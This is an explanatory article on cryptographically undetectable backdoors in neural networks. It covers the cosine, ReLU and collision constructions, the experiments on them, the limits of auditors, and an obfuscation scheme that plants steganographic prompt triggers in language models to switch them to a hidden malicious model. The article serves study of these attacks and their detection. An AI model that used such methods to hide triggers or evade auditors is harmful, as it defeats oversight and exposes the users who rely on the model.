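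One of these problems, GapSVP, is to decide whether the shortest nonzero vector in a lattice is shorter than a given length or longer than a given multiple of that length. The other, SIVP, is to find a full set of short, linearly independent vectors in the lattice. Both problems allow an approximation factor that grows polynomially with the lattice's dimension.

The proof turns a distinguisher for models into an algorithm for these problems.

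1. A solver receives CLWE pairs (y, z) and keeps only the vectors y whose z is close to ½.
2. If z was unrelated to y, the vectors that remain are ordinary Gaussian vectors. If z came from a secret s, they are Gaussian pancakes.
3. Each vector has only k coordinates, so the solver places them at k randomly chosen positions, the same for every vector, and fills the other d − k positions with fresh Gaussian numbers.
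4. The solver uses m of these vectors as a hidden layer, draws the phases and trains the output weights in the normal way. The result is an honest model in one case and a backdoored model in the other.
5. The solver runs the distinguisher on the model and thereby learns which kind of pairs it received.
6. Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient algorithm for telling the two kinds apart would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for both lattice problems.

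The theorem assumes hardness for quantum computers as well as ordinary ones because of step 6. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reports that Vafa, Vaikuntanathan and others have since given a simpler reduction that does not need a quantum computer.

The security comes from the k coordinates that carry the secret, because step 3 fills the rest with noise that anybody could generate. Making the trigger smaller therefore weakens the guarantee. For an input with 10,000 coordinates, c = 4 gives a trigger that changes only 10 of them, but the proof then relies on lattice problems in 10 dimensions, which are easy. Practical lattice-based encryption uses hundreds of dimensions. The theorem still holds because it concerns what happens as d grows, and k grows with d. A publisher with a network of fixed size would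 need a much larger k.

### What an honest training record proves

In this construction, an auditor could not detect the backdoor if the publisher handed over the training data, the code, the finished model and even the list of random numbers. The random numbers look like Gaussian noise. Detectors that search the training data for poisoned examples find nothing, because the data contain none.

The publisher could also supply a cryptographic proof that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would be valid, since the publisher did do that. To rule out the backdoor, the auditor would also need assurance about where the random numbers came from.

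### A ReLU network with one direction of raised variance

Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network of ReLU units, a more common kind of unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network computes ReLU(⟨gᵢ, x⟩) for each of a set of random Gaussian vectors gᵢ, averages the results, and outputs +1 if the average exceeds a threshold, which is the only parameter that training sets.

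The publisher picks a secret direction v, a vector of length 1 with k non-zero coordinates, and raises the variance of the weights along v from 1 to 1 + θ. The key holder adds λv to the input, for some λ greater than 1/θ. This spreads out the values ⟨gᵢ, x⟩. Because ReLU sets negative values to zero and keeps positive ones, a wider spread gives a higher average, which can push the average above the network's threshold. The backdoor can change the output from −1 to +1, but not from +1 to −1.

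Finding v is a problem that statisticians call Sparse PCA. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which data vary most, and Sparse PCA looks for such a direction that involves only a few coordinates. Earlier researchers linked the difficulty of Sparse PCA to the planted clique problem. In this version, each pair of nodes in an n-node graph has an even chance of being connected, and the solver has to decide whether somebody has planted a clique, a group of nodes that are all connected to each other.

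In a random graph with n = 10,000 nodes, the largest clique that occurs by chance has about 20 nodes, so a planted clique of 50 is unmistakable once found. But no known polynomial-time algorithm reliably finds planted cliques much smaller than √n, which is 100 here.

The range of θ that keeps v hidden is narrow. Suppose the network has 10,000 inputs and m = 10,000 features, and v has k = 10 equal non-zero entries. With θ = 1, the weights attached to those 10 inputs have a variance of 1.1. An auditor who computes the variance for each input would expect values between about 0.94 and 1.06 in a network without a backdoor, so the 10 inputs would stand out. To avoid this, θ has to stay below roughly k/√m, which is 0.1 in this example.

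At that level, though, the secret direction gives the key holder very little advantage. For an input of length 1, the average is about 0.40, and a useful threshold must lie near that value. Adding 3v to an input at right angles to v raises the average to 1.32. Adding any other vector of length 3 at right angles to the input still raises it to 1.26, because a longer input always spreads out the values. Unless the system rescales its inputs to a fixed length, an outsider can cross the threshold almost as easily as the key holder.

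Van Harskamp built the ReLU network and trained it to decide whether a point lies inside a circle. The honest version was right 54.62% of the time, barely better than guessing, so his experiment could not show whether the backdoor works. Goldwasser and colleagues offered the ReLU construction mainly to show that their approach does not depend on cosines, and gave only a proof sketch for it.

### How do the two assumptions compare?

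The lattice assumption is the stronger foundation. Bruna and colleagues showed that an efficient method for spotting randomly generated pancakes would solve the lattice problems for every lattice, including the hardest. Cryptographers have also studied these problems closely while choosing encryption standards to resist quantum computers, and the best known algorithms take time exponential in the dimension.

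The planted clique assumption is about random networks and has no such link to the hardest cases. Many researchers believe it, and a large body of work in statistics depends on it, but no widely used encryption does. The problem can also be solved by testing every group of about 2 log₂ n nodes, which takes roughly n^(2 log₂ n) steps. That is more than polynomial but far less than exponential.

The assumptions also support different degrees of undetectability. Goldwasser and colleagues claim that a distinguisher's advantage is negligible against both backdoors. Planted clique can't guarantee this, because anyone can count connections. In the example above, planting a clique of 50 nodes adds about 600 connections to a total of 25 million, and chance makes the total vary by about 3,500. A distinguisher that answers "planted" whenever the count is higher than expected has an advantage of about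 0.07.

For a clique of q nodes, this advantage scales roughly as q²/n. If q grows more slowly than √n, the advantage tends to zero, written o(1). But it never falls below a fixed multiple of 1/n, so it is not negligible. An auditor can run a similar test on the ReLU network by adding up the squares of all the weights. With θ = 0.1 in the example above, this gives an advantage of about 0.03.

With such an advantage, an auditor would need a few thousand independent models from the same publisher to reach a fairly reliable verdict. If the lattice assumption holds, the corresponding advantage against the cosine network shrinks faster than any inverse polynomial, so collecting a realistic number of models would not help.

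### Implementations

Van Harskamp also built the cosine network and tested it on the circle task. The honest model was right 99.36% of the time and the backdoored model 99.31%. When he added the secret vector to the inputs, nearly every answer flipped and accuracy fell to 6.62%. Adding random noise instead lowered accuracy to 50.19%.

In September 2026, Collins and colleagues published a more thorough implementation to find out whether planting the backdoor takes specialised cryptographic software. It uses only numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries for numerical work. Their main model had 64 inputs, 1,200 features and a secret with 10 non-zero coordinates, and they trained it on 6,000 examples. Its accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% for a clean model.

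At first, the backdoor flipped fewer predictions than the theorem guarantees. The researchers traced this to the tolerance, the greatest distance they allowed between ⟨g, s⟩ and the nearest half-integer. Their program had set it to 0.1, which meant the errors in 1,200 features could add up to more than the model's margin. With a tolerance of 0.001, the backdoor flipped almost as many predictions as the theorem guarantees.

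| Tolerance | Method of drawing the weights | Flipped by the secret key | Flipped by a random key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Draw and discard | 82.8% | 49.0% |
| 0.001 | Draw and discard | 99.8% | 48.8% |
| 0.001 | Exact formula | 99.9% | 50.0% |

The simpler way to produce the weights is to draw Gaussian vectors and discard those whose inner product with s is not close enough to a half-integer. At a tolerance of 0.001, this rejects about 499 of every 500 draws. Collins and colleagues therefore derived a formula for picking a layer first and then a position within it, so that no draws are discarded.

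They ran six statistical tests at each of these settings. Some checked whether the weights follow a bell curve and whether any direction has unusual variance. Others compared the outputs of backdoored and clean models, such as the share of positive answers. None found a significant difference. They then repeated the main tests for ten combinations of network size and secret size, with secrets of 5 to 40 coordinates in inputs of 64 to 128. In every combination, the weights passed the tests and, at the stricter tolerance, the key flipped at least 99.9% of predictions.

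These results are good evidence that the mechanism works and that ordinary programming skills are enough to build it. They are much weaker evidence of undetectability, because the tests are general-purpose and none of them searches for evenly spaced layers along an unknown direction. To check that the tests were sensitive enough, the researchers also compared two clean models and again found no difference. This shows that the tests raise few false alarms, but not that they can detect a backdoor, since even a highly sensitive test should find no difference between two models from the same distribution.

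The networks are also tiny by cryptographic standards, and Collins and colleagues warn that their results don't show networks of this size to be secure. They expected detection to become easier as the secret filled more of the input, but found no such trend. The reduction in the 2022 paper suggests that detection should instead become harder, because a secret with more coordinates corresponds to a lattice problem in more dimensions.

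### What can an outsider do without the key?

The cosine network is the 2022 construction with a backdoor strength below one. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that someone without the key can efficiently do better than the key holder.

The experiments suggest one way this could happen, though Christ and Gunn may have had another attack in mind. In the tests by Collins and colleagues, a random key flipped about half of all predictions. An outsider who can query the model therefore needs about two attempts, on average, to find a random vector that flips the prediction for a given input. Ten attempts would all fail in about one case in a thousand.

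The outsider can probably also succeed with a change much smaller than the secret vector. Adding a vector of length r to an input leaves an average correlation of e^(−2π²r²) between the old and new values of a feature. At r = 0.5 this is below 1%, so the model's new answer has little to do with the old one, and the classifier is easy to fool without any backdoor. The secret vector in the main experiment has a length of 6.3, more than twelve times as much.

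Theorem 6.3 is still true because it concerns only whether an auditor can tell backdoored models from honest ones. Undetectability also implies that the outsider's attack works about equally well on both, since otherwise an auditor could detect backdoored models by running the attack.

The key is still somewhat useful in practice because it works on nearly every input at the first attempt, without any queries to the model, and its holder can prepare a triggered input in advance. That could help a lot if a fraudster has only one chance to submit a loan application. But the user of such a model was already vulnerable to anyone willing to experiment with it.

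The observation weakens the argument by Goldwasser and colleagues that undetectable backdoors are an obstacle to certifying robustness. That argument requires an honest training algorithm that produces robust models. If outsiders can easily fool honestly trained cosine networks, the algorithm that trains them does not meet that requirement, and certifying the networks as robust would be a mistake even without a backdoor.

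### A leaked trigger exposes the publisher

Because the cosine backdoor is replicable, Snoogle's first customer could recover s and set up a rival profile-cleaning business the same day.

The leak also gives the auditor proof of tampering, because anyone who knows s can compute ⟨gᵢ, s⟩ for every feature. In a backdoored network with the stricter tolerance, practically all of these values lie within 0.001 of a half-integer. In an honest network, each has about a 1 in 500 chance of lying that close, and the chance that all 1,200 do is less than 1 in 10^3,000. A publisher could hardly pass this off as a coincidence, or as a watermark added for a legitimate purpose, as it might with a signature circuit.

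Collins and colleagues point out that the key holder adds the same vector each time they use the backdoor, so even without a matching original, an operator who logs inputs might notice the same offset recurring in otherwise unrelated cases. Theorem 6.3 does not rule out this kind of detection, because its distinguisher is given the model and the training data but no triggered inputs.

### The random layer never learns

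In both constructions, the weights of the single hidden layer stay exactly as the publisher drew them. Modern image classifiers and language models have many layers, and training adjusts all of them.

If a publisher planted the pancake pattern and then trained the hidden layer too, the backdoor would still be undetectable, by the same argument as before, but it might stop working. With a secret of length 6.3, moving a feature's weights by 0.04 along s shifts ⟨g, s⟩ by a quarter, and adding s then no longer reverses that feature. Moving them by 0.08 cancels the reversal altogether. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a white-box undetectable backdoor can be made to survive such training.

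Adding s must also produce a valid input. This is possible when the input is a list of measurements that can take any value, and roughly possible for the pixels of an image. There is no comparable way to add a small vector of fractions to the words of a sentence.

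## Would unlimited computing power help the auditor?

An auditor with unlimited computing time could expose the pancake and clique backdoors by trying every possible secret direction. In 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that even this auditor could barely detect, because the honest and backdoored weights come from almost the same distribution. But this backdoor gives the key holder a weaker kind of control, and the proof covers only an unusual class of networks.

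### What the network has to look like

The network can have many layers, but the first must compress the input using random weights that training never changes. This layer multiplies the input, a list of n numbers, by a matrix **A** of Gaussian weights with only m rows, where m is much smaller than n. Random compression is a standard tool in data processing. Johnson and Lindenstrauss showed in 1984 that it roughly preserves the distances within any fixed set of points, and that the required m grows only with the logarithm of the number of points.

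The remaining layers must be bi-Lipschitz, meaning they can't stretch or shrink the distance between two points by more than fixed factors. The limit on shrinking is harder to meet. ReLU violates it by turning every negative number into zero, so the network has to use leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small factor such as 0.01. The later layers also can't reduce the number of values, because a linear layer that does so gives some different inputs the same output.

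Finally, the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255. Because **A** has more columns than rows, anyone can solve linear equations to find a non-zero vector v with **A**v = 0. Adding v to an input would leave the output unchanged. If inputs could have any number of decimal places, an outsider could shrink v to fit the permitted range. If they could be whole numbers of any size, the outsider could enlarge v until rounding its entries to whole numbers hardly mattered. Bogdanov, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Robustness of Hypergrid Johnson-Lindenstrauss*, gave evidence that the problem becomes hard when inputs must be both whole and bounded.

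### How the publisher plants the secret vector

The backdoor key is a vector z of n random entries, each +1 or −1. The publisher chooses **A** so that **A**z is very close to zero. Then **A**(x + z) = **A**x + **A**z ≈ **A**x. The later layers cannot amplify a small difference by much, so the model gives x and x + z almost the same output.

To produce one row of **A**, the publisher can draw an ordinary Gaussian row and shift it along z. Suppose z is (1, −1, 1, 1) and the row is (0.8, −0.5, 1.1, 0.4). Their inner product is 2.8. Subtracting 0.7 times z from the row gives (0.1, 0.2, 0.4, −0.3), and the inner product with z becomes 0. The actual procedure aims for a tiny random number instead of exactly 0. In a wide network the shift is small. With 784 inputs, it typically changes each weight by about 0.03, while the weights have a standard deviation of 1. The publisher repeats this for every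 row with the same z, then trains the rest of the network honestly.

### What a collision can and cannot do

A collision is a pair of different inputs with almost the same output. When the inputs are far apart, researchers call the collision an invariance-based adversarial example, because the output barely changes when it should change a lot. With the 2022 backdoors, by contrast, a small change to the input reverses the answer.

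Collisions could do harm in systems that compare inputs. These systems often use an embedding model, which turns each input into a list of numbers, with similar inputs getting nearby lists. For example, a factory monitor might embed each set of sensor readings and raise an alarm when the result moves far from the previous one. The key holder could shift every reading by one unit, or by ten units if they add 10z, without setting off the alarm. A system that searches for duplicates could also report a match between two different records.

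The key holder can't choose the output, though. If Snoogle's loan classifier had this backdoor, adding z to a refused application would leave it refused. The key holder can also make two inputs collide only if they differ by a multiple of z. The publisher needs z to be random, because an auditor could guess a predictable z and confirm it with a single multiplication. Adding z to a photograph therefore looks like adding grain, and a similar output for a grainy copy is often correct. Bogdanov and colleagues leave open whether a publisher could hide a stronger form of control in the same way.

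### Theorem 7

The strength of this backdoor is a ratio:

strength = (smallest output distance an efficient attacker without the key can achieve) / (largest output distance between x and x + z, over all inputs x).

The attacker may choose any two different inputs. At a strength of 1,000, the key holder's worst collision is 1,000 times closer than the best one an outsider can find.

Theorem 7 applies to every efficient training algorithm whose models meet the three requirements. It guarantees a backdoored version of the algorithm with two properties, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors:

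- The total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, with all their weights, is at most √(m/n).
- The backdoor's strength is at least 2^(n/m) / (√(nm) · D), where D measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances.

The bound on strength depends on the assumption that lattice problems are hard, but the bound on detection does not. Bogdanov and colleagues formulate this assumption as the hardness of Learning With Errors (LWE), the problem of solving linear equations whose answers contain small random errors. Both bounds improve as the first layer compresses more, so a publisher does not have to trade strength against secrecy.

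Corollary 3 of the paper shows that with m = √n and a depth of n^(1/4), the strength grows exponentially in √n. For an input with 10,000 coordinates, this means 100 rows and 10 layers. The calculation below uses leaky ReLU with the usual factor of 0.01 and again ignores constants.

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| 2^(n/m) | 1.3 × 10^30 |
| Reduction for ten layers of leaky ReLU | 10^20 |
| Reduction for the size of the first layer | 10^3 |
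| Guaranteed strength if the other layers stretch all directions equally | 1.3 × 10^7 |

In *Backdoors in ML*, a guest lecture at MIT, Vafa (2026) says the theorem has no hard constraint on depth. But depth weakens the guarantee, because each extra layer of this kind divides the strength by 100. The trained weights can weaken it too. If each of the nine later matrices stretches some directions seven times as much as others, the guaranteed strength in the example falls below 1, and the theorem no longer assures the key holder of any advantage. Corollary 3 formally allows a stretching ratio of about 79 at this size, but its exponential growth would then appear only in much larger networks.

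### How well could any auditor do?

In the example, √(m/n) is 0.1. If the total variation distance were exactly 0.1, the best possible auditor would guess right 55% of the time. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) applies the same limit to poisoned training data. Even a detector that knows both distributions exactly errs with probability at least ½ minus half the distance between them.

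An auditor who sums the squared weights in a spreadsheet can do almost as well as one with unlimited computing power. Forcing **A**z towards zero removes nearly all of each row's component along z, which lowers the sum by about m. In the example, an honest first layer has an expected sum of 1,000,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,400, and the backdoor lowers the expected sum by 100. An auditor who answers "backdoored" whenever the sum is below 999,950 has an advantage of about 0.03. Theorem 4 of the paper shows that the advantage of this test is of order √(m/n), so unlimited computing power can improve on it by at most a constant and a logarithmic factor.

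This advantage is small but not negligible in the cryptographic sense. With m = √n it equals n^(−1/4), which falls more slowly than 1/n. Reducing it tenfold takes an input with 10,000 times as many coordinates, whereas adding a few bits to an encryption key reduces the chance of guessing it by as much. An auditor with about 3,400 independent models from the same publisher, all honest or all backdoored, could add up the squares in all of them and be wrong only 2% of the time. "Statistically undetectable" is therefore a stronger claim than the one for the cosine network in that it holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power, but a weaker one in that it allows the auditor a larger advantage.

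### Why finding a collision proves nothing

An auditor with unlimited time could test all 2^n vectors of plus and minus ones and would find z. But honest networks contain vectors like z too, so finding one would not prove that the network has a backdoor.

Suppose n = 100 and m = 10, and the publisher makes every entry of **A**z smaller than 0.02 in size. For a random vector of plus and minus ones, these entries are typically around 10. The chance that all ten are below 0.02 is about 1 in 10^28, but there are 1.3 × 10^30 possible vectors, so an honest matrix has about 136 vectors that meet this condition on average. In a backdoored matrix, the auditor would find z and −z among a similar number of accidental ones and have no way to distinguish them.

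An auditor with unlimited computing power could still count a matrix's collisions. Bogdanov and colleagues show that the backdoored procedure produces a given matrix with probability proportional to its honest probability times this count. The best possible test is therefore to answer "backdoored" when the count is higher than expected. If every honest matrix had the same count, the two distributions would be identical. Most of the proof shows that the count varies little when the first layer compresses strongly. Some variation remains, partly because matrices with slightly smaller weights have slightly more collisions, but the sum of the squared weights already reveals that part of the variation.

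Nobody with a realistic computer can find any of these collisions. According to the 2025 paper by Bogdanov and colleagues, a matrix that compresses tenfold should shrink some vector with entries of −1, 0 and 1 to roughly 1/60,000 of the expected length. The best efficient algorithms they know of find vectors that shrink only to about a third of the expected length, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Lattice assumptions rule out efficient methods only for shrinkage factors well below 1/√n. For larger factors, the researchers can show only that certain families of algorithms fail, including those that fix the entries one at a time.

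Unlimited computing power is more useful to a defender who has to judge a particular input. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who changes a function's answer on a randomly chosen trigger and few other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with its trigger. An unlimited defender can use random examples to predict what the answer should be, repeat this with fresh examples, and raise an alarm if most predictions differ from the function's actual answer. This works almost every time if the altered inputs are rare enough for the class of functions involved. The defence relies on the backdoor changing an answer that can be predicted from the rest of the function, so it doesn't apply to the collision backdoor, which doesn't replace any original answer.

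### Experiments

Bogdanov and colleagues trained an embedding model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale images of clothing in ten categories. The first layer reduced the 784 pixels to 256 values. A simple classifier using the embeddings was about 89% accurate, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The researchers added a scaled-up z to make the change visible. They also had to make the images greyer to keep every pixel in range, which reduced the accuracy to about 86.5%. In their illustration, the embedding of an ankle boot was much closer to that of its altered copy than to that of another ankle boot. They report that the gap can reach orders of magnitude, depending on the parameters.

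The experiment shows that a useful network can meet the requirements and that the collisions work, but Theorem 7 guarantees little for a network in this range. The first layer compresses only about threefold, so 2^(n/m) is about 8, and the formula gives a strength below 0.02. Summing the squared weights would detect the backdoor with an advantage of about 0.16. The researchers did not estimate the total variation distance for this network.

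In a second experiment, a vector was planted in matrices with 100 columns, and several algorithms searched for an equally good one. The table gives the length of **A**z for the planted vector and for the best vector that each of three algorithms found.

| Rows | Planted | Shortest column | One entry at a time | Solve and round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 × 10^−10 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 2.6 × 10^−10 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
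| 30 | 3.3 × 10^−10 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

The planted vector z beat the best rival by a factor of 190 million to 390 million, which the researchers round up to a strength of about 10^9. But this backdoor is no longer statistically hidden. The chance that an honest matrix with 10 rows maps any vector of plus and minus ones so close to zero is less than 1 in 10^70, so an auditor with unlimited computing power who found z would have proof of tampering. Bogdanov and colleagues acknowledge that very strong backdoors are not statistically hidden. They think it plausible that efficient auditors would still miss them, but have not proved it.

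They also tried LLL, a standard algorithm for finding short vectors in lattices, on matrices with up to 50 columns. With 10 columns for every 3 rows, LLL failed to find z unless the publisher pushed **A**z too close to zero. They expect rounding errors to make it fail on larger matrices. This is weak evidence of security, because cryptographers have stronger lattice algorithms and software that avoids rounding errors, and they consider 100 dimensions small.

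### The backdoor as proof of authorship

The same vector could help a publisher prove that it trained a model. The publisher reveals z, and anyone can check the claim by running the model on z and on a list of zeros to see whether the outputs are nearly the same. Such vectors also exist for honestly trained models, but nobody can find one efficiently. Someone who presents one must therefore have planted it, obtained it from whoever planted it, or done an astronomical amount of computing.

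Revealing z works as proof only once, since anyone can then repeat it. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof instead, which convinces a checker that someone knows a secret without disclosing it. Such protocols are often slow, but the researchers expect this one to be practical because the check is simple.

The scheme is imperfect evidence of authorship. The first layer is public and frozen, so a competitor could copy it and train new layers on top. The key would then also work on a model that the key holder had not trained. A thief could also weaken the proof by altering the first layer slightly. With 10,000 inputs, random noise of 0.001 per weight shifts each entry of **A**z by about 0.1, far more than the planted value. A publisher that can prove authorship this way also holds a working backdoor, whatever its intentions.

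### Which real networks meet the requirements?

Bogdanov and colleagues cite precedents for each requirement separately, but they built their own network to meet all three. In most networks, including language models, the first layer is trained. Ordinary classifiers also fail the bi-Lipschitz requirement, because they end with a few scores, one for each category. The researchers therefore chose an embedding model, and even then every layer after the first had to keep or increase the number of values. Some developers limit how much their networks can stretch distances, to protect against adversarial examples, but the theorem also requires a limit on how much the network can shrink them.

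A network that fails the bi-Lipschitz requirement can still be unsafe. If its later layers discard information, a planted collision in the first layer still carries through to the output, and the weights are just as hard to tell from honest ones. But the publisher loses its exclusive power to produce collisions, because outsiders can look for them in the later layers. In an ordinary classifier, collisions are easy to find, since thousands of different boots get the same label. Real embedding models have a similar weakness. The 2025 paper cites several studies of "adversarial semantic collisions", in which inputs with different meanings get nearly the same embedding.

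The closest practical match may be a system without any later layers. It compresses whole-number data with a fixed random matrix and compares the results directly, for instance to search for near-duplicates. Theorem 7 covers this case too, so whoever supplies the matrix could plant a backdoor in it. Users can avoid the problem by generating their own random matrix, but they can't do that with a finished network because its later layers depend on the publisher's matrix.

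## Does program obfuscation extend the result to language models?

The white-box backdoors described so far depend on a layer of random weights that training doesn't change, and language models have no such layer. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis and colleagues show that a publisher can train any network by any method and then hide a backdoor by obfuscating the finished network. The result extends to language models, but only if honest publishers obfuscate their models in the same way.

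### Indistinguishability obfuscation

An obfuscator rewrites a program to make it hard to understand without changing what it does. Ideally, the rewritten program would reveal nothing beyond its inputs and outputs, but Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that no obfuscator can do this for every program. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) describes indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) as the weaker, workable goal that this proof did not rule out.

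The definition concerns Boolean circuits, which are arrangements of AND, OR and NOT gates acting on bits. An iO algorithm has to meet two conditions:

- The obfuscated circuit gives the same output as the original on every input.
- If two circuits have the same size and give the same output on every input, no efficient algorithm can tell an obfuscation of one from an obfuscation of the other, except with negligible advantage.

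In *Indistinguishability obfuscation*, Jain, Lin and Sahai state the condition for programs in general and add that the two programs must have the same running time.

For example, "x AND (y OR z)" needs two gates and "(x AND y) OR (x AND z)" needs three, but they always give the same answer. A programmer can pad the first with a gate that does nothing, so that both have three. After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently tell which formula the programmer started from. For circuits this small, the obfuscator could print a table of all eight answers, which would be the same for both. A circuit with 100 input bits would need a table with 2^100 rows, so larger circuits require cryptography. In 2021, Jain and his co-authors showed that iO exists if certain natural cryptographic assumptions hold.

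### Why obfuscating the signature backdoor is not enough

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether natural training procedures could have backdoors that are both non-replicable and white-box undetectable. They considered obfuscating the whole model to hide the signature backdoor's verification circuit from an auditor, but concluded that the guarantees of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) are not strong enough for this.

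They did not elaborate, but there are two clear gaps. First, the definition of iO covers only circuits that agree on every input, and the honest and backdoored models disagree on every input that carries a valid signature for the opposite answer. The definition excludes them even though nobody without the key can find such an input. Second, the definition compares two obfuscated circuits, but a naturally trained model is not obfuscated.

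Kalavasis and colleagues closed the first gap with a cryptographic device and the second with an assumption about how honest publishers behave.

### From network to circuit and back

The dishonest publisher follows five steps:

1. Train a network f in the ordinary way.
2. Convert f into a Boolean circuit C.
3. Add the backdoor to C.
4. Obfuscate the resulting circuit with iO.
5. Convert the obfuscated circuit back into a neural network.

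An honest publisher follows the same steps except step 3. Kalavasis and colleagues call this the honest obfuscated pipeline, and its output is the reference distribution for their theorem.

Step 2 rounds every input, a number between 0 and 1, down to k binary digits. With four digits, 0.7 becomes 0.1011 in binary, or 0.6875. If the network's output never changes by more than L times the largest change in any input, rounding shifts the output by at most L/2^k. With L = 10 and k = 20, the shift is less than 0.00001.

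Step 5 builds the gates out of ReLU units. For two bits a and b, OR is their maximum, which equals a + ReLU(b − a), and AND is their minimum, which equals b − ReLU(b − a). NOT is 1 − a. Reading the digits of an input is harder. The first binary digit jumps from 0 to 1 at exactly 0.5, but the output of a ReLU network is continuous, so the network misreads inputs very close to this or any other digit boundary. The construction therefore runs the circuit on 2n + 1 slightly shifted copies of an input with n coordinates and takes the median answer. More than half of the copies are always far enough from every boundary to be read correctly.

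This keeps the network's size polynomial, but a polynomial size can still be very large. The final network contains 41 copies of the obfuscated circuit for a loan application with 20 numbers, and 301,057 copies for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

### The backdoor logic

The backdoor in step 3 uses a pseudorandom generator, PRG, which stretches a short random seed into a longer string that appears random. Suppose it turns a 128-bit seed into a 256-bit string. The publisher picks a secret seed s\* and stores PRG(s\*) in the circuit, together with the verification key of a signature scheme.

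The circuit splits each input into an ordinary part x_C and a trigger part, which may hold a seed and a signature. If the seed expands to the stored string and the signature on x_C is valid, the circuit outputs Ĉ(x_C), where Ĉ is a second circuit chosen by the publisher. Otherwise it outputs C(x_C). For a classifier, Ĉ can give a fixed answer, such as "approve".

The trigger occupies the least significant bits of the input. Suppose a loan application contains 20 numbers of 42 bits each. If the first 10 bits of each number form the ordinary part, the remaining 32 bits per number provide 640 bits in total, enough for a 128-bit seed and a 512-bit signature. Inserting the trigger changes each number by less than a thousandth of its range.

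### Why the backdoor is undetectable and non-replicable

The main result of Kalavasis and colleagues, Theorem 1.5, is that if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) exist, every honest obfuscated pipeline has a backdoor for neural networks that is both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

The proof of undetectability turns the backdoored circuit into the honest one without giving an auditor any chance to notice.

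1. Replace the stored string PRG(s\*) with 256 truly random bits. An auditor who noticed the change in the obfuscated circuit could tell the generator's outputs from random bits, which no efficient algorithm can do.
2. There are 2^256 possible strings, and at most 2^128 of them come from a seed. The chance that the random string has a seed is therefore at most 1 in 2^128.
3. If it has no seed, no input can trigger the backdoor. The circuit still contains Ĉ, but it now gives the same output as C on every input.
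4. Two circuits with the same function and size are indistinguishable after obfuscation. The altered circuit therefore looks just like an obfuscated honest one.

Converting the circuits back into networks does not help the auditor. The conversion is efficient and public, so anyone who could distinguish the networks could also distinguish the circuits by first converting them into networks.

The signature check alone couldn't support this argument, because every verification key has valid signatures, so the backdoor would always be active. Kalavasis and colleagues also rejected a lock based on a logic puzzle that has a solution in backdoored models and none in honest ones. Such puzzles are believed to be hard in the worst case, but an auditor might happen to know the answer to the one in the model. If the lock uses a random seed instead, the auditor could know the seed only by a lucky guess.

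Every triggered input reveals s\*, so non-replicability depends on the signature alone, as in the 2022 construction. According to the paper, obfuscation is essential here because an auditor could otherwise read the secret signing key in the network. This seems to be a mistake, since the circuit as written contains only the verification key.

### What the honest publisher has to do

The proof fails at step 4 if honest models are not obfuscated, because iO does not guarantee that an obfuscated circuit is indistinguishable from an ordinary network. A theorem about arbitrary training methods needs some condition of this kind, because if honest training were deterministic, an auditor who knew the data could repeat it and compare the weights.

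Step 4 also requires the two circuits to be the same size, and the backdoored one is larger. The honest publisher therefore has to pad its circuit with useless gates until the sizes match, which the proof leaves implicit. For a classifier, the padding only has to match the seed and signature checks. For a language model, Ĉ may be a complete second language model, so the honest circuit would need roughly as many useless gates as useful ones.

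Goldwasser and colleagues asked about natural training procedures. The 2024 theorem applies to procedures that end in obfuscation, so it leaves their question open.

### Hiding the trigger in text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Because tokens come from a finite list, converting a language model to a circuit is simpler than converting a classifier and needs no rounding. Inserting the trigger is harder, because a word has no least significant digits to overwrite.

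Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic function, which hides a message inside another text. It consists of an encoder σ, which takes a prompt x and a string m of M bits and returns an altered prompt, and a decoder σ⁻¹ that recovers the string:

σ⁻¹(σ(x, m)) = m for every prompt x and every string m.

The key holder triggers the backdoor by encoding s\* in the prompt. The obfuscated circuit decodes every prompt it receives and checks whether the result stretches to the stored string.

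The equation is the only formal requirement. An encoder that replaced the whole prompt with a coded string would satisfy it, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a triggered prompt looks ordinary or keeps its meaning. The researchers intend triggered prompts to do both, but building an encoder that achieves this is outside the scope of their paper. They illustrate the idea with spelling, where a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common typo for 1. At one bit per word, a 128-bit seed would need 128 words, about 64 of them misspelled. Most readers would notice that, and a spelling corrector would erase the trigger. Kalavasis and colleagues accept that such defences work against their examples, but expect modified attacks could get around them.

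Their Theorem 4.9 assumes one-way functions, iO and a steganographic function. Under these assumptions, the backdoored language model is white-box undetectable among obfuscated honest ones. On a triggered prompt, it outputs exactly what a malicious language model chosen by the publisher would. This gives the key holder far more control than reversing a yes-or-no answer would, because the malicious model can respond differently to each triggered prompt.

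How long the control lasts depends on the decoder. A language model usually generates one token at a time, with the prompt and all the text so far as its input. Applied to a single step, the theorem guarantees the malicious model's behaviour only for the next token. For the rest of the answer, the decoder must still recover s\* after the model's output has been added to the prompt, and the equation above does not ensure this.

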